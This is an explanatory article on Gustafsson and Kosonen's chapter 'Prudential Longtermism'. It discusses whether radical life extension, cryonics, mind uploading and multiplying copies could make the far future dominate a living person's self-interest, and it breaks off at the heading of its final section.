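# Gustafsson and Kosonen's "Prudential Longtermism": self-interest, radical life extension and the far future

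## What is prudential longtermism, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Prudential longtermism is the view that, for at least some people alive today, most of what they personally stand to gain or lose from our actions lies more than a century ahead. In philosophy, "prudential" means self-interested, so an outcome has prudential value for a person to the extent that it is good for that person. In *Prudential Longtermism*, the philosophers Johan E. Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen argue that a small chance of an extremely long life, or of many future copies of oneself, could be enough to make the view true. Prudential longtermism also offers a way to reach longtermism, the moral view that the far future matters most, for people whose ethics seemed to rule it out.

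### The usual case, and why some people can resist it

Longtermism, as the chapter defines it, is the claim that the far-future effects of our acts mainly determine our expected influence on the value of the world. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £1,000 has an expected value of £100, although it never pays exactly that.

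The case for longtermism rests on multiplying a small probability of affecting the far future by the very large number of people who might live in it. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that a typical mammalian species lasts about a million years, which would leave humans another 700,000, and that Earth could in principle support human life for 500 million years or more. A conservative estimate of the expected number of future people is 10<sup>14</sup>, over 10,000 for each person now living. On that figure, someone who lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 100 million lives in expectation, which no ordinary short-term project can match. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the future is large and that we can influence it, for example by reducing the risk of early extinction. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny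 probabilities and the value of the far future*, gives the same reasoning but worries that it seems wrong to let very small probabilities of huge payoffs settle what to do.

The calculation also needs the moral assumption that adding good lives to the world makes it better. Total utilitarians accept this because they rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, whoever those people turn out to be. Many others do not accept it. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better *for someone*. Parfit grants in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that such principles are not obviously mistaken, since we may well doubt that something could be bad if it is bad for nobody.

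Person-affecting views seem to block longtermism, by an argument with these steps:

1. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. It is neither better nor worse for a person to exist than never to exist.
3. Almost anything we do now changes which people will exist in the far future.
4. So the only people we can make better off are those who already exist, and perhaps those who will exist very soon.
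5. All of those people will be dead before the far future begins.

If all this is right, nothing we do can make the far future better or worse in the way that counts.

Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Small disturbances to people's lives shift the timing of conceptions, and so change who is born, and these shifts spread. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, gives the example of a carbon policy that, compared with business as usual, changes when and how people conceive, and therefore who will exist. Suppose that the policy also makes the climate of the year 2300 far more pleasant. The people who enjoy that climate would not have been worse off without the policy, because they would never have been born, and other people would have lived in the hotter climate instead.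 Assuming that coming into existence is not itself a benefit, the policy has therefore benefited none of the people who enjoy the better climate.

That last assumption is disputed. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite Bernard Williams, Derek Parfit and John Broome as holding that existence cannot be better for a person than non-existence, and Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz as holding that it can. Not all related views conflict with longtermism, either. Some philosophers think that creating a happy life does not make the world better but that creating a miserable one makes it worse, and they may have strong reasons to care about the far future just to prevent misery there.

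Gustafsson and Kosonen set these disputes aside and challenge the last of the five steps, which looks like the safest. That step is a claim about biology and technology, not ethics, and they think nobody is justified in being completely certain of it.

### The definition

Gustafsson and Kosonen define Prudential Longtermism relative to a person. It is true of someone if and only if the far-future effects of our acts mainly determine those acts' overall influence on that person's expected prudential value. It might be true of a healthy thirty-year-old but false of someone with a week to live. If it is false of everybody now living, then moral views on which only existing people count do lead to the rejection of longtermism, as the argument above suggests. But that argument fails if Prudential Longtermism is true of enough of them.

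Prudential Longtermism has a weak and a strong version. *Weak* Prudential Longtermism holds for a person when our influence on that person's prospects is mostly determined by far-future effects, so that the far future matters more to them in expectation than the near future. *Strong* Prudential Longtermism requires that far-future effects overwhelmingly determine this influence, so much that a self-interested person could often ignore the short term. Gustafsson and Kosonen define "mostly" and "overwhelmingly" numerically, in expected life-years, and count the far future as starting 100 years from now.

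The word "influence" matters in these definitions. If a person were certain to live for a million years whatever anybody did, most of their welfare would lie in the far future, but our acts would not affect whether they got it. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore define our influence by comparing options. Some things we could do would leave a given person with no hope of anything good after the short term, while others might give them a great deal, and our influence is the difference between the two. This test is easy to pass, because a person can nearly always do something fatal. It does not show how much difference there is between the options that a sensible person would consider.

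Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that if some long-shot technology would add enough years to a person's life, then even a small chance of it accounts for most of that person's expected future life. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million extra years, for instance, comes to 1,000 years in expectation, about twenty times what a thirty-year-old can otherwise look forward to. They do not predict that people now alive will live for thousands of years. They allow that the technologies they discuss may be far-fetched, and they state that they do not claim that any of them is likely to work. A reader can therefore think that life extension will almost certainly fail and still accept the conclusion, provided that the remaining chance of success is large enough and that expected value is the right guide when the chance is so small.

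### Whose future counts as one's own

The far future can bear on the self-interest of a person alive today only if it contains somebody they have reason to care about in the way they care about themselves. Philosophers discuss this as the question of *what matters in survival*, and the standard example is the teletransporter. A traveller steps into a machine on Earth. It scans her body, destroys it, and transmits the scan to Mars, where another machine builds a living copy with all her memories and plans.

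One can ask whether the woman on Mars *is* the traveller. One can also ask whether the traveller, knowing how the machine works, should look forward to the copy's holiday as she would to her own, or regard stepping in as equivalent to dying. Her answer depends on which relation to a future individual she thinks justifies that kind of concern. If it is psychological continuity, meaning an overlapping chain of memories and similar links, the copy gives her what she wants from survival. If it is having the same brain, the trip is as bad as death, even if the copy is happy about it. Much of the chapter depends on this choice, because some of the technologies it discusses would preserve a person's psychology without preserving their current brain.

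The far future could also matter to people who will not live to see it and have no prospect of a longer life. Samuel Scheffler has argued that, for many of us, the value of what we do now depends on there being later generations to carry it on. Someone who spends a career on a cure that will take two centuries to find may reasonably feel that the work would lose its point if humanity were to die out in one century. If Scheffler is right, Prudential Longtermism might be true of such people without any new technology, since facts about the far future would help determine how well their lives are going today. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge this possibility but set it aside. They assume that far-future effects can alter a living person's well-being only through some future individual for whom that person is justified in having self-interested concern. They add that Scheffler himself denies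 that the existence of later generations gives us *prudential* reasons, and that Hilary Greaves has objected to him on that point. The stakes would also be much smaller on Scheffler's view, because a person could lose at most the worth of one ordinary lifetime's activities, whereas a very long life would contain many times as much welfare.

### Where the idea came from

The main elements of the argument are more than twenty years old. Bostrom (2003), in the article "Astronomical Waste", calculated what humanity loses by being slow to settle the galaxies around it. Even if only biological humans count, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. One might expect a total utilitarian to conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible. Bostrom drew the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades costs only a sliver of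 the whole, while a catastrophe costs everything. If the usable future is a billion years long, one percentage point of it is ten million years' worth, and hence a total utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in exchange for lowering existential risk by a single percentage point. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.)

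Bostrom then asked what a person-affecting utilitarian should do, which depends on how long existing people might live. If they have no real chance of reaching that vast future, each would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. That would be terrible, but in the same broad range as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would not override every other concern. However, given the poor record of technology forecasters, Bostrom considered it unwarranted to assign a probability of less than, say, 1% to the necessary breakthroughs coming in time for some people now alive. Even a 1% chance of an astronomically large good can have astronomical expected value.

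Forecasters' past errors are a good reason not to set the probability at zero, but a weaker reason to set it at 1% rather than 0.01%, because they don't single out any particular figure. The argument also depends on how much a person could gain from such riches. As Bostrom observed, extra money does little for people who already have plenty, so the conclusion requires extra years and expanded mental powers to remain worth having long after extra money stops being so. He thought it by no means clear that their value must fall sharply, but that is not an argument that it doesn't.

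If the assumptions hold, the total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed. The person-affecting utilitarian also wants humanity to survive, but wants existing people to live to see the benefits. They must therefore weigh the chance that existing people die in a catastrophe against the chance that they die of old age during the delay that caution requires.

Carl Shulman took this further in a blog post, *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019). He was answering the philosopher Michael Plant, who had used a person-affecting view to argue for concentrating on short-run benefits to creatures with long lives, such as humans and dogs, but not chickens. On the version at issue, the people who count are "necessary" people, who will exist whichever option we choose. Shulman described three ways there might be astronomically many of them, or an astronomical amount at stake for them.

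One of Shulman's cases was life extension, on which he quoted Bostrom at length and added that faster thinking could pack more subjective years into each calendar year. Another was distant aliens. Our influence can't travel faster than light, so nothing we do can change who is born in a remote part of the universe until the first effects arrive there, perhaps millions of years from now. Everyone alive there at that moment is a necessary person with respect to our choices today. If some alien civilisations have long lifespans, their members might still be alive when help or harm from Earth reaches them. His remaining case was fission, in which one person has two or more successors, each psychologically continuous with the original. If that continuity makes all the successors necessary people, the necessary population can grow without limit. Shulman noted that if fission amounts to death instead,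 it changes very little.

The aliens would mostly be born long after today, so they count for someone who cares about all necessary people but not for someone who cares only about people who exist now. Life extension matters to both. It is also the case that fits a theory of self-interest, since a stranger thriving in another galaxy does not improve anyone's own prospects.

At about the same time, the link with prudence appeared as an analogy in the longtermist literature itself. In a footnote to the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill imagined that we would live until the Earth became uninhabitable, and asked how much attention prudence would then require us to give to the future. Gustafsson and Kosonen assigned a probability to this supposition.

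In the abstract of a draft of *Prudential longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022) told readers that there could be an enormous amount of value in the far future "for you", thanks to a combination of four technologies: anti-ageing; cryonics, or freezing the brain or body after legal death in the hope of later revival; uploading, or scanning a brain and running a simulation of it on a computer; and biological uploading, or building a living copy from such a scan. The abstract of the later preprint claims only that "some contemporary person" might have so much at stake, because of a small chance of anti-ageing and uploading. All four technologies remain in the text, but Gustafsson and Kosonen no longer suggest that the conclusion holds for every reader. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists the published chapter with an abstract that opens in the same words as the preprint's.

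The chapter is the fourth in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a 608-page open-access volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad and published by Oxford University Press. Another chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, came out on 18 August 2025, according to a forum post about it, and the hardback of the book followed on 2 September.

Bostrom and Shulman had already seen that long lives could make the far future matter to people who care only about those who already exist. Neither specified how likely a technology would have to be, or how long a life it would have to offer, before the far future outweighed the near. Shulman also left open whether a person's copies count at all, and so did not address how much a thousand of them would be worth to the original. Gustafsson and Kosonen supply those thresholds and a theory of how much copies are worth. They also separate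 the claim about self-interest from the moral conclusions people might draw from it, so they can apply it to several moral theories besides utilitarianism, and to plain selfishness. In a footnote, they propose the name "effective prudentialism" for the wider project and ask why people who take such care over the 10% of their income they give away should be careless with the other 90%.

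## Can one very long life make the far future dominate?

The simplest way for people alive today to have a stake in the far future is to live that long. Treatments that stop or reverse ageing might allow that, although people who never aged would still die of accidents and illness. To estimate how long such people would live, Gustafsson and Kosonen use the death rate of an age group barely affected by ageing. In the United States in 2019, 0.13% of people aged 30 died before they turned 31. Someone who faced that risk every year would have a life expectancy of 1/0.0013, or about 770 years. They would have a 27% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 0.00022% chance of surviving for 10,000.

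### Anti-ageing and the two thresholds

Weak Prudential Longtermism requires more expected years of life after the next 100 years than within them. Suppose that anti-ageing works for someone, meaning that it arrives in time and they use it successfully. Their expected years within the next century are then the sum of their chances of surviving one year, two years, and so on up to 100:

0.9987 + 0.9987<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9987<sup>100</sup> ≈ 93.7

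The other 675 or so of their 770 years come later. If anti-ageing does not work, a 30-year-old American can expect about 50 more years, and Gustafsson and Kosonen count all of these as falling within the century. If q is the probability that it works, the weak form holds when

675q > 93.7q + 50(1 − q)

which is true once q is above about 8%. At exactly 8%, the person can expect 54 years of life after the next century and 53.5 within it. The comparison assumes that a year in the far future is about as good to live through as a year now.

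The same calculation gives a lower threshold for older people, about 2.5% for someone with 15 years left, because they have fewer ordinary years to weigh against the long shot. However, they also have less time to wait for a treatment. Younger adults may miss out too, since the gerontologist Eileen Crimmins has argued that the necessary interventions may have to happen very early in life. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that it may already be too late for anyone who can read their paper.

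Large-scale catastrophe matters more to the result. The 0.13% figure covers ordinary injury and illness but leaves out rare events such as major wars and human extinction. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk over the next century. If extinction were that likely in every century, life expectancy without ageing would fall from 770 years to about 320, and the threshold would rise from 8% to about 25%.

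Trials in people so far give little basis for choosing a credence on either side of these thresholds. Life Biosciences' *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration* reports that, in the first human test of a gene therapy meant to make aged cells behave like young ones, three glaucoma patients tolerated an eye injection for 56 days and two of them improved on a visual field test. The company's chief scientific officer said in Scientific American's *World-first*, in June 2026, that the company was not yet trying to rejuvenate the whole body. Moel, Harinath and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year*, followed 114 healthy adults who took either a placebo or low doses of rapamycin, a drug that extends the lives of mice. After 48 weeks they found no significant change in visceral fat, their main measure, although the eight women on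 the higher dose gained lean tissue.

The strong form is much harder to reach. Gustafsson and Kosonen require at least 10,000 times as many expected years after the next century as within it, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary. With the 0.13% yearly risk of death that a 30-year-old American faces today, the ratio is only about seven to one, even if anti-ageing is certain to work. To get to 10,000, a person would need a life expectancy of about a million years, which requires a yearly risk of no more than one in a million, 1,300 times lower than today's.

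Uncertainty about the treatment makes the requirement stricter. Suppose someone gives anti-ageing a 10% chance of working and will almost certainly survive the next century if it does. They can expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 years in the near term, so they need 550,000 expected years after that. Those years can come only from the 10% of cases in which the treatment works, so in those cases the person must expect to live about 5.5 million years, which requires a yearly risk of death of one in 5.5 million. At a credence of 1%, the risk would have to be about one in 50 million.

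### Cryonics

People who die before anti-ageing treatments arrive might still benefit from them through cryonics, which is meant to preserve people so that they can later be revived. Technicians can now preserve a brain by vitrification, in which water in the tissue hardens like glass instead of forming crystals that would damage the cells. Scientists disagree about whether revival could ever work, and even if it did, the stored brain might have lost its memories. For those who think psychological continuity is what matters in survival, reviving a patient with none of their original memories would be no better for that patient than reviving a stranger. On the same-brain view, which Thomas Nagel and Peter Unger hold, the patient could get what they wanted from cryonics even without those memories.

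Cryonics can raise a person's chance of benefiting from anti-ageing, which helps support the weak form. It cannot establish the strong form, because a revived person can still have accidents. A new body would help with many injuries but not with those that destroy the brain, and the yearly risk of such an injury after revival would again have to be at most one in a million. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that cryonics and anti-ageing together support at most the weak form. They value both mainly because several hundred extra years might be long enough for someone to perfect uploading.

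### Surviving as a simulation

A simulated mind has no body to injure, and Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that it could run for a very long time if civilisation survives and people have some interest in keeping it running. But unless the simulation's welfare rises greatly over time, the yearly chance that war, lack of money or a change of priorities ends it permanently would again have to be tiny, about one in a million.

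The simulation's life must also be worth something to the person whose brain it came from, so the simulation has to be conscious. On a hedonist theory, which identifies well-being with pleasant experience, a simulation without experiences has no well-being. The relation that matters in survival must also hold between the original person and the simulation, and on the same-brain view it cannot.

On the psychological view, uploading can succeed if the simulation inherits the person's memories and the rest of their mental life, and if it is acceptable for this continuity to have an unusual cause. Memories normally last because the same brain survives, but the simulation has them because a machine copied them. Parfit argued that any cause will do. Someone who insists on the normal cause will reject uploading even if the copy is perfect.

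Another theory, the phenomenal view, holds that what matters is belonging to the same stream of consciousness. Two experiences are directly connected if a person has them together, as when someone listening to music hears one note pass into the next. Overlapping connections of this kind form a stream. It is hard to see how a stream could pass from a brain to a computer through a stored scan. The philosopher Barry Dainton proposes replacing the brain piece by piece with silicon parts that do the same job, so that the stream is never broken. This works only if silicon can support consciousness. If it can't, the patient's experience would fade away as the parts were replaced, but the patient would still report that everything was fine, because the new parts do the same job as the old ones.

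### How forgetting shrinks a long life

A simulation that runs for thousands of years will change, and may eventually remember nothing about the person it began as. If direct psychological connectedness is what matters, the simulation's life after that point is worth nothing to the original person, however long it lasts. If continuity is what matters, an unbroken chain of psychological links is enough for that later life to have value for the original person, though one might still doubt that thousands of partial links make as strong a relation as a single complete one.

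Gustafsson and Kosonen divide a life into person-slices, each a part of the person at one time. The strength of a direct link between two slices is the share of the earlier slice's psychology that the later one keeps or remembers. They find it compelling that the strength of a chain is the product of the strengths of its links. If each year's self keeps 90% of the previous year's psychology, the relation has a strength of 81% after two years and about 35% after ten. If several chains connect the same two slices, the strongest one counts, and it may be a single direct link.

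To see what follows for a long simulation, they let each slice last a year, with the same welfare u, and let it keep a share w of the slice before. They also assume that a slice directly remembers only its immediate predecessor. (The preprint has "successor", which must be a slip.) To the original person, the simulation is then worth

uw + uw<sup>2</sup> + uw<sup>3</sup> + … = uw/(1 − w)

This total is finite even if the simulation runs for ever. If each year's self keeps 99% of the previous year's self, an endless life is worth 99 years at full strength. About 63 of those come from the first 100 years and only 36 from all later years, so not even the weak form holds. The table gives the same calculation for other retention rates, in years at full strength.

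| Share kept each year | Value of the first 100 years | Value of all later years | Ratio of later to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 95 | 904 | 9.5 |
| 99.99% | 99.5 | 9,900 | 99.5 |
| 99.9999% | 100 | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

The weak form requires a person to retain about 99.3% of their psychology each year, and the strong form requires 99.9999%. These requirements resemble those for accidents because the formula is the same. Losing a millionth of one's psychology each year reduces the value of the future exactly as much as a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death.

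Biological people forget too, so the anti-ageing result is also at risk, as Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge in a footnote. If anti-ageing is certain to work for someone who has a yearly death risk of 0.13% and keeps 99% of their psychology from year to year, their next century is worth about 59 years at full strength and everything after it only about 28. The 8% threshold is irrelevant for this person, because no credence in anti-ageing is high enough to make the far future dominate.

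Treating distant welfare as worth less in this way may look like the bias towards the near future that many philosophers condemn. Arif Ahmed objects that one should always take the same attitude to welfare at the same distance in time. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply with an example. Suppose you know on Monday that you will lose many of your memories on Thursday and very few before then. It seems reasonable to care more on Monday about how Wednesday goes for you than you will care about Friday on Wednesday. Each day is two days ahead, but the memory loss falls between Wednesday and Friday.

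A simulation might choose not to keep its old memories. Each slice has a selfish reason to want the next one to remember it, because that gives it a larger stake in the future. But self-interest is plausibly about the future, so a slice has little reason to preserve its own distant past and may prefer to use the storage for something more useful. If every slice kept everything from the one before, the demand for storage would grow without end. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention a possible exception for simulations that accept evidential decision theory, on which people should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. For such a simulation, deleting its old memories would be evidence that its later selves will delete their memories of it, which gives it a reason to keep its own.

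It may be easier to preserve only the original person's memories, since that person does not need every later self to be remembered. Those memories are a fixed amount of data, and the person could try to arrange before the upload for the simulation to keep some of them permanently. The relation would then never fall below a certain strength, because a direct link counts whenever it is stronger than the chain. If a tenth of the original psychology survived for good, ten million years of simulation would be worth about a million years at full strength, which is roughly what the strong form requires. Those years would count even for someone who cares only about direct connectedness. The convergence in the table therefore depends on forgetting never levelling off. However, the later selves would have to honour an arrangement that does nothing for them.

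Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest a different escape, in which welfare could rise faster than the strength of the relation falls. If people keep 99% of their psychology each year, welfare growth of just over 1% a year is enough to stop the total from converging. But after 10,000 years, welfare would have to be more than 10<sup>43</sup> times its starting level, and the strong form requires growth to continue for much longer. The escape is more believable when retention is close to perfect, though it still requires a very large increase in welfare. With 99.999% retention, welfare would have to become about 22,000 times as high over a million years.

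### Would a very long life be worth having?

A life might also become dull long before it reached a million years. Larry Temkin says he has played his favourite music, mostly rock from the late 1960s and early 1970s, so often that it no longer gives him much pleasure. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that if life in the far future were bound to become neutral, neither good nor bad, anti-ageing would make no difference to how much welfare people had then. But they advise Temkin to "try some new music" and think it unlikely that we would run out of pleasures.

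That is a fair answer to Temkin but a weaker one to Bernard Williams, whom they cite for a similar complaint. Williams thought that someone with a settled character would eventually have had every experience that could mean much to them. If their character changed enough for them to enjoy new things, they might have no reason now to look forward to that future. Forgetting raises the same problem. A simulation that had forgotten a song could hear it again for the first time, but on the multiplicative view every such loss weakens its relation to the original person. Even if boredom set in late, so that life without ageing became neutral after 300 years, the credence in anti-ageing that the weak form requires would rise from 8% to about 45%.

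A further objection is to adding up welfare over a life. If the value of a life is the sum of the welfare in it, then for any wonderful life, however long, there is a better one that is barely worth living at every moment but lasts far longer. J. M. E. McTaggart discussed this implication in 1927 and accepted it. It is a one-person version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Weighted continuity allows another version, in which the additional years are as pleasant as the rest but belong to selves barely related to the original person. Enough of these years would still be better for that person than a shorter life among close successors.

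Gustafsson and Kosonen find these results less counter-intuitive than the original about populations, and they defend them with an argument in three steps:

1. Take a life of 100 years at a welfare level of 10. Adding 10,000 years at a level of 0.1 does not make it worse for the person, since every added year is slightly good.
2. The longer life has an average level of just under 0.2. A life of the same length with a constant level of 0.2 contains slightly more welfare and spreads it evenly, so it seems better.
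3. If the third life is better than the second, and the second is at least as good as the first, then the third is better than the first.

By repeating these steps with longer additions, one can reach a life as close to neutral as one likes.

Ranking lives by their average welfare would avoid this result, but it has worse implications. If a life contains 50 years at a welfare level of 10, adding one year of mild suffering, at −1, lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 50 mildly pleasant years, at 1, lowers it to 5.5. The average view therefore ranks the year of suffering as the better addition. If the average covers only future years, the value of dying immediately is also undefined, because there are no years to average.

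The second of the three steps is the easiest to resist. The even life has lost everything that made the first 100 years wonderful, and some people will deny that any number of faintly pleasant years could make up for that. They can still accept the anti-ageing thresholds, which assume that later years are about as good as present ones. A more damaging objection is that equally good years are worth less the more of them a person has already had. The weak form may survive this objection if the decline is slow, but a million years of life could be worth far less than 10,000 times as much as the next hundred.

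## Can a small chance of many copies make the far future dominate?

A single long life is unlikely to hold 10,000 times as much value after the next century as within it, because accidents or forgetting would usually cut it short. But anyone who can run one simulation of a brain can run a thousand. Gustafsson and Kosonen rest the strong form of Prudential Longtermism mainly on that possibility. Shulman had already noticed that splitting could multiply the people who count. Whether it would also multiply what is at stake for the original person depends on how we should add up welfare across branches.

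### One copy for four years, or two for three

Suppose someone is about to be uploaded, with three possible outcomes. Every year of simulated life is equally good, and the person stands in the relation that matters in survival to both simulations.

| Outcome | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | none |
| A+ | 4 years | 1 year |
| B | 3 years | 3 years |

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that B is the best of these for the original person:

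1. A+ is at least as good as A. The first simulation gives the person what they want from survival in A, and it is exactly the same in A+. The only change is that there is also a second simulation, which has a good year.
2. B is better than A+, since one simulation loses a year and the other gains two.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

This supports what they call the Prudential Total View. On this view, the value of a future for someone is the sum of the welfare of every later self in every branch, weighted by how strongly each self is related to the person now. If every self gets full weight, A is worth 4, A+ is worth 5 and B is worth 6. Nils Holtug had formulated a similar additive view that used whole persons instead of momentary selves.

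The main rival is the Prudential Average View, which treats splitting like a lottery with an equal chance of continuing as each branch. On this view A is worth 4, B is worth 3 and A+ only 2.5. The lottery takes place at each split because a plain average over all the final branches would give a branch too much weight if it later split again. If a person split in two, and one of the two later split into 99, that one would account for 99 of the 100 final branches, and its welfare would far outweigh the other's even in the years before the later split.

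The Average View also implies that adding suffering can be better for someone than adding happiness. Suppose that one simulation has a welfare of 13. Adding two more with a welfare of 1 each lowers the average to 5, while adding one with a welfare of −1 lowers it only to 6. Adding the miserable copy is therefore better on the Average View, whereas adding the two mildly happy ones is better on the Total View, since the total is then 15 rather than 12.

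Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives a harsher example against dividing one's concern among one's successors. Anna will have one successor, Lefty, with a welfare of −100. She can arrange to have a second, Righty, with a welfare of −10, but Lefty's welfare will then fall to −180. That seems plainly worse for her, yet her successors' average welfare rises from −100 to −95. Thornley thinks the relation that matters is intrinsic, so how much Lefty's welfare matters to Anna depends only on how she and Lefty are related, not on whether Righty exists. If Lefty and Righty were each to receive half of her brain and live well, she would gain nothing by bribing the surgeon to drop one half.

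These arguments make it hard to deny that a good second branch adds something, but they don't show that the billionth adds as much as the second. Someone could accept the arguments about A, A+ and B and still think that extra copies are worth less and less to the original person, as extra years of life might be. The strong form requires the value to keep growing as copies are added.

### Could splitting be a kind of death?

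Some people will object much earlier, because they think that a person who splits in two does not survive. Noonan (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*. Lefty and Righty, who result from the split, are two people, so they cannot both be the original, and nothing favours one over the other. On the usual psychological account of identity, the original therefore ceases to exist, although that person would have survived if just one half of the brain had been transplanted into a new body. So a person who wants to go on existing would defeat that aim by making a second copy.

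Parfit used the same case to argue that our own continued existence is not what we fundamentally want. It would be irrational to pay for the destruction of one healthy successor just to count as having survived. And no one who expects torture would be relieved to learn that they will first split into two people, who will both be tortured in their place.

Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, supports Parfit's conclusion by arguing that on almost any account, identity depends implausibly on outside facts, both in fission and in extremely long lives. He argues that nothing of moral importance could depend on such facts, so identity does not matter morally. This helps with the objection that splitting is death, but it is awkward for anyone who came to Prudential Longtermism from a person-affecting view. Such views usually need a sharp line between helping an existing person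 and creating a new one, while Kowalczyk concludes that it often makes no moral difference whether you or someone else benefits from your sacrifice.

The "multiple occupancy" view, which Noonan defends against an ethical objection, also avoids the conclusion that splitting is death. It holds that there were two people all along, who shared a body until they split. On this view, nobody dies, but each person has only one future. Outcome A gives one person four years, and B gives each of two people three. Making more copies doesn't make anyone's life longer.

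The objection comes from Jacob Ross. In one of his cases, a person can have either one successor, who is tortured for ten years, or two, one tortured for ten years and the other for nine. Nobody has an important reason to prefer the second option. But if a coin toss decides which of the two successors is tortured for nine years, each can expect 9.5 years, and a self-interested person would seem to have a reason to choose that option. Noonan replies that the person who would exist in the first option is no better off in the second, which only adds another person with a terrible life.

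Ross's case is also a problem for the Prudential Average View, which counts two successors as 9.5 years of torture and one as ten. The Total View gives the right answer because it compares 19 years with ten. But Gustafsson and Kosonen cite Ross as arguing against a similar view, and according to Noonan, he holds that Parfit's position also has counter-intuitive implications in some cases of splitting and merging.

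### Many copies with poor lives

The Total View has an unwelcome implication of its own, which Gustafsson and Kosonen call the Prudential Repugnant Conclusion. For any number of copies with wonderful lives, some larger number with lives barely worth living would be better for the original person. For example, ten copies with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 1,000, while 10,001 copies with a welfare of 0.1 each have a total of 1,000.1. Like the result about long, dull lives, this conclusion has a second version, in which the copies are happy but barely related to the original.

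Gustafsson and Kosonen accept both versions, because repeating the argument from A to B with more copies leads to them. As with a single long life, one can reject the step that evens out the welfare, here from A+ to B, and hold that no number of dull lives outweighs an excellent one. Someone who does so can still value a large number of *good* copies, so rejecting the Prudential Repugnant Conclusion does not by itself defeat the strong form.

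It may matter more to someone's reasons for holding a person-affecting view. Thornley imagines a world in which everyone is at the start of a wonderful life but could instead split immediately into many people whose lives are barely worth living. A person-affecting view that counts these successors as existing people, adds up their welfare and requires us to do what is best will require the split if there are enough successors. Many people adopt person-affecting views partly to avoid this sort of result, and Thornley concludes that these views lose most of their apparent advantage.

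### How fast would the copies have to multiply?

On the Total View, each copy, like the original, can increase its own stake in the future by making more copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore expect the number of copies to explode. They think this growth would outweigh the fading of continuity, so that in expectation most of the original person's prudential value would come from copies in the far future.

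The need to replace outdated scans would add to the pressure. The relation that matters runs forwards in time, so copies built from a Monday scan are successors of the person as she was on Monday, but not as she is on Tuesday. They are related to her on Tuesday as Righty is to Lefty. If she wants a stake in new copies on Tuesday, she needs a new scan, and each existing copy needs its own new scan for the same reason.

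Gustafsson and Kosonen give no rates for this growth, so the rates used here are only an example. If the number of copies grows by 20% a year and each year's selves keep 90% of the previous year's psychology, the total weighted value grows by 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), despite rapid forgetting. If this began today, it would have to continue for about 220 years to satisfy the strong form, and by then one person would have more than 10<sup>17</sup> copies. After 1,000 years there would be about 10<sup>79</sup>, close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

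So growth at a constant percentage must end fairly soon. If civilisation spread through space at a steady speed, its resources would grow roughly with the cube of time, and any such power of time eventually loses to fading at a constant rate. Suppose a person has t<sup>3</sup> copies after t years:

- With 90% retention, the value per year peaks after about 28 years, and less than 1% of the total comes after the first century.
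- With 99% retention, it peaks after about 300 years, and the later years are worth about 50 times as much as the first century. The weak form holds but the strong form does not.
- With 99.8% retention, the strong form holds as well.

A single simulation needed 99.9999% retention for the strong form. Copying makes the strong form far easier to reach, but forgetting still matters, and so does delay. With 99% retention, the same expansion starting 2,000 years from now would be worth only about one good year in total to someone alive today. A core of original memories would remove this limit if later selves kept it permanently.

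Everyone's copies would also compete for the same computers. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that merging could prevent this. If a later self remembers the lives of several earlier branches, it is a successor of all of them, and each branch has a stake in its future. Parfit imagined beings who merge every autumn and divide every spring, and whose interests would therefore largely overlap. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that merging may be harder than splitting. It may also be bad for each branch on their own account of continuity, because a merged mind with limited memory might keep only a small part of each one.

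Copies could also be valuable as insurance. A person with successors on both Earth and Mars could survive a catastrophe that destroyed all life on one planet, so they would be less vulnerable than someone who survived only as a single simulation.

### Living copies

Nobody had uploaded a human being by late 2026. Researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but that brain has only about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion.

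Gustafsson and Kosonen offer biological uploading as an alternative in case simulations are not conscious. A machine would build living people from a scan, as the teletransporter does. These people would do as well as conscious simulations if psychological continuity is what matters, but a body built from stored data probably would not qualify if what matters is belonging to the same stream of consciousness.

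Gustafsson and Kosonen propose a more gradual procedure for those who hold the latter view. A surgeon divides the brain, puts each half in a separate body, and completes each half with a replica of the missing one. Both resulting people would continue the original stream, and both could divide again. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 people, each with less than 0.1% of the original brain on average. Someone who thinks that having the same brain is what matters would presumably have lost interest well before the tenth round. Those who care only about the stream, and not about their psychology, would not need a scan, since any compatible half-brain would do.

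### Betting on a tiny chance

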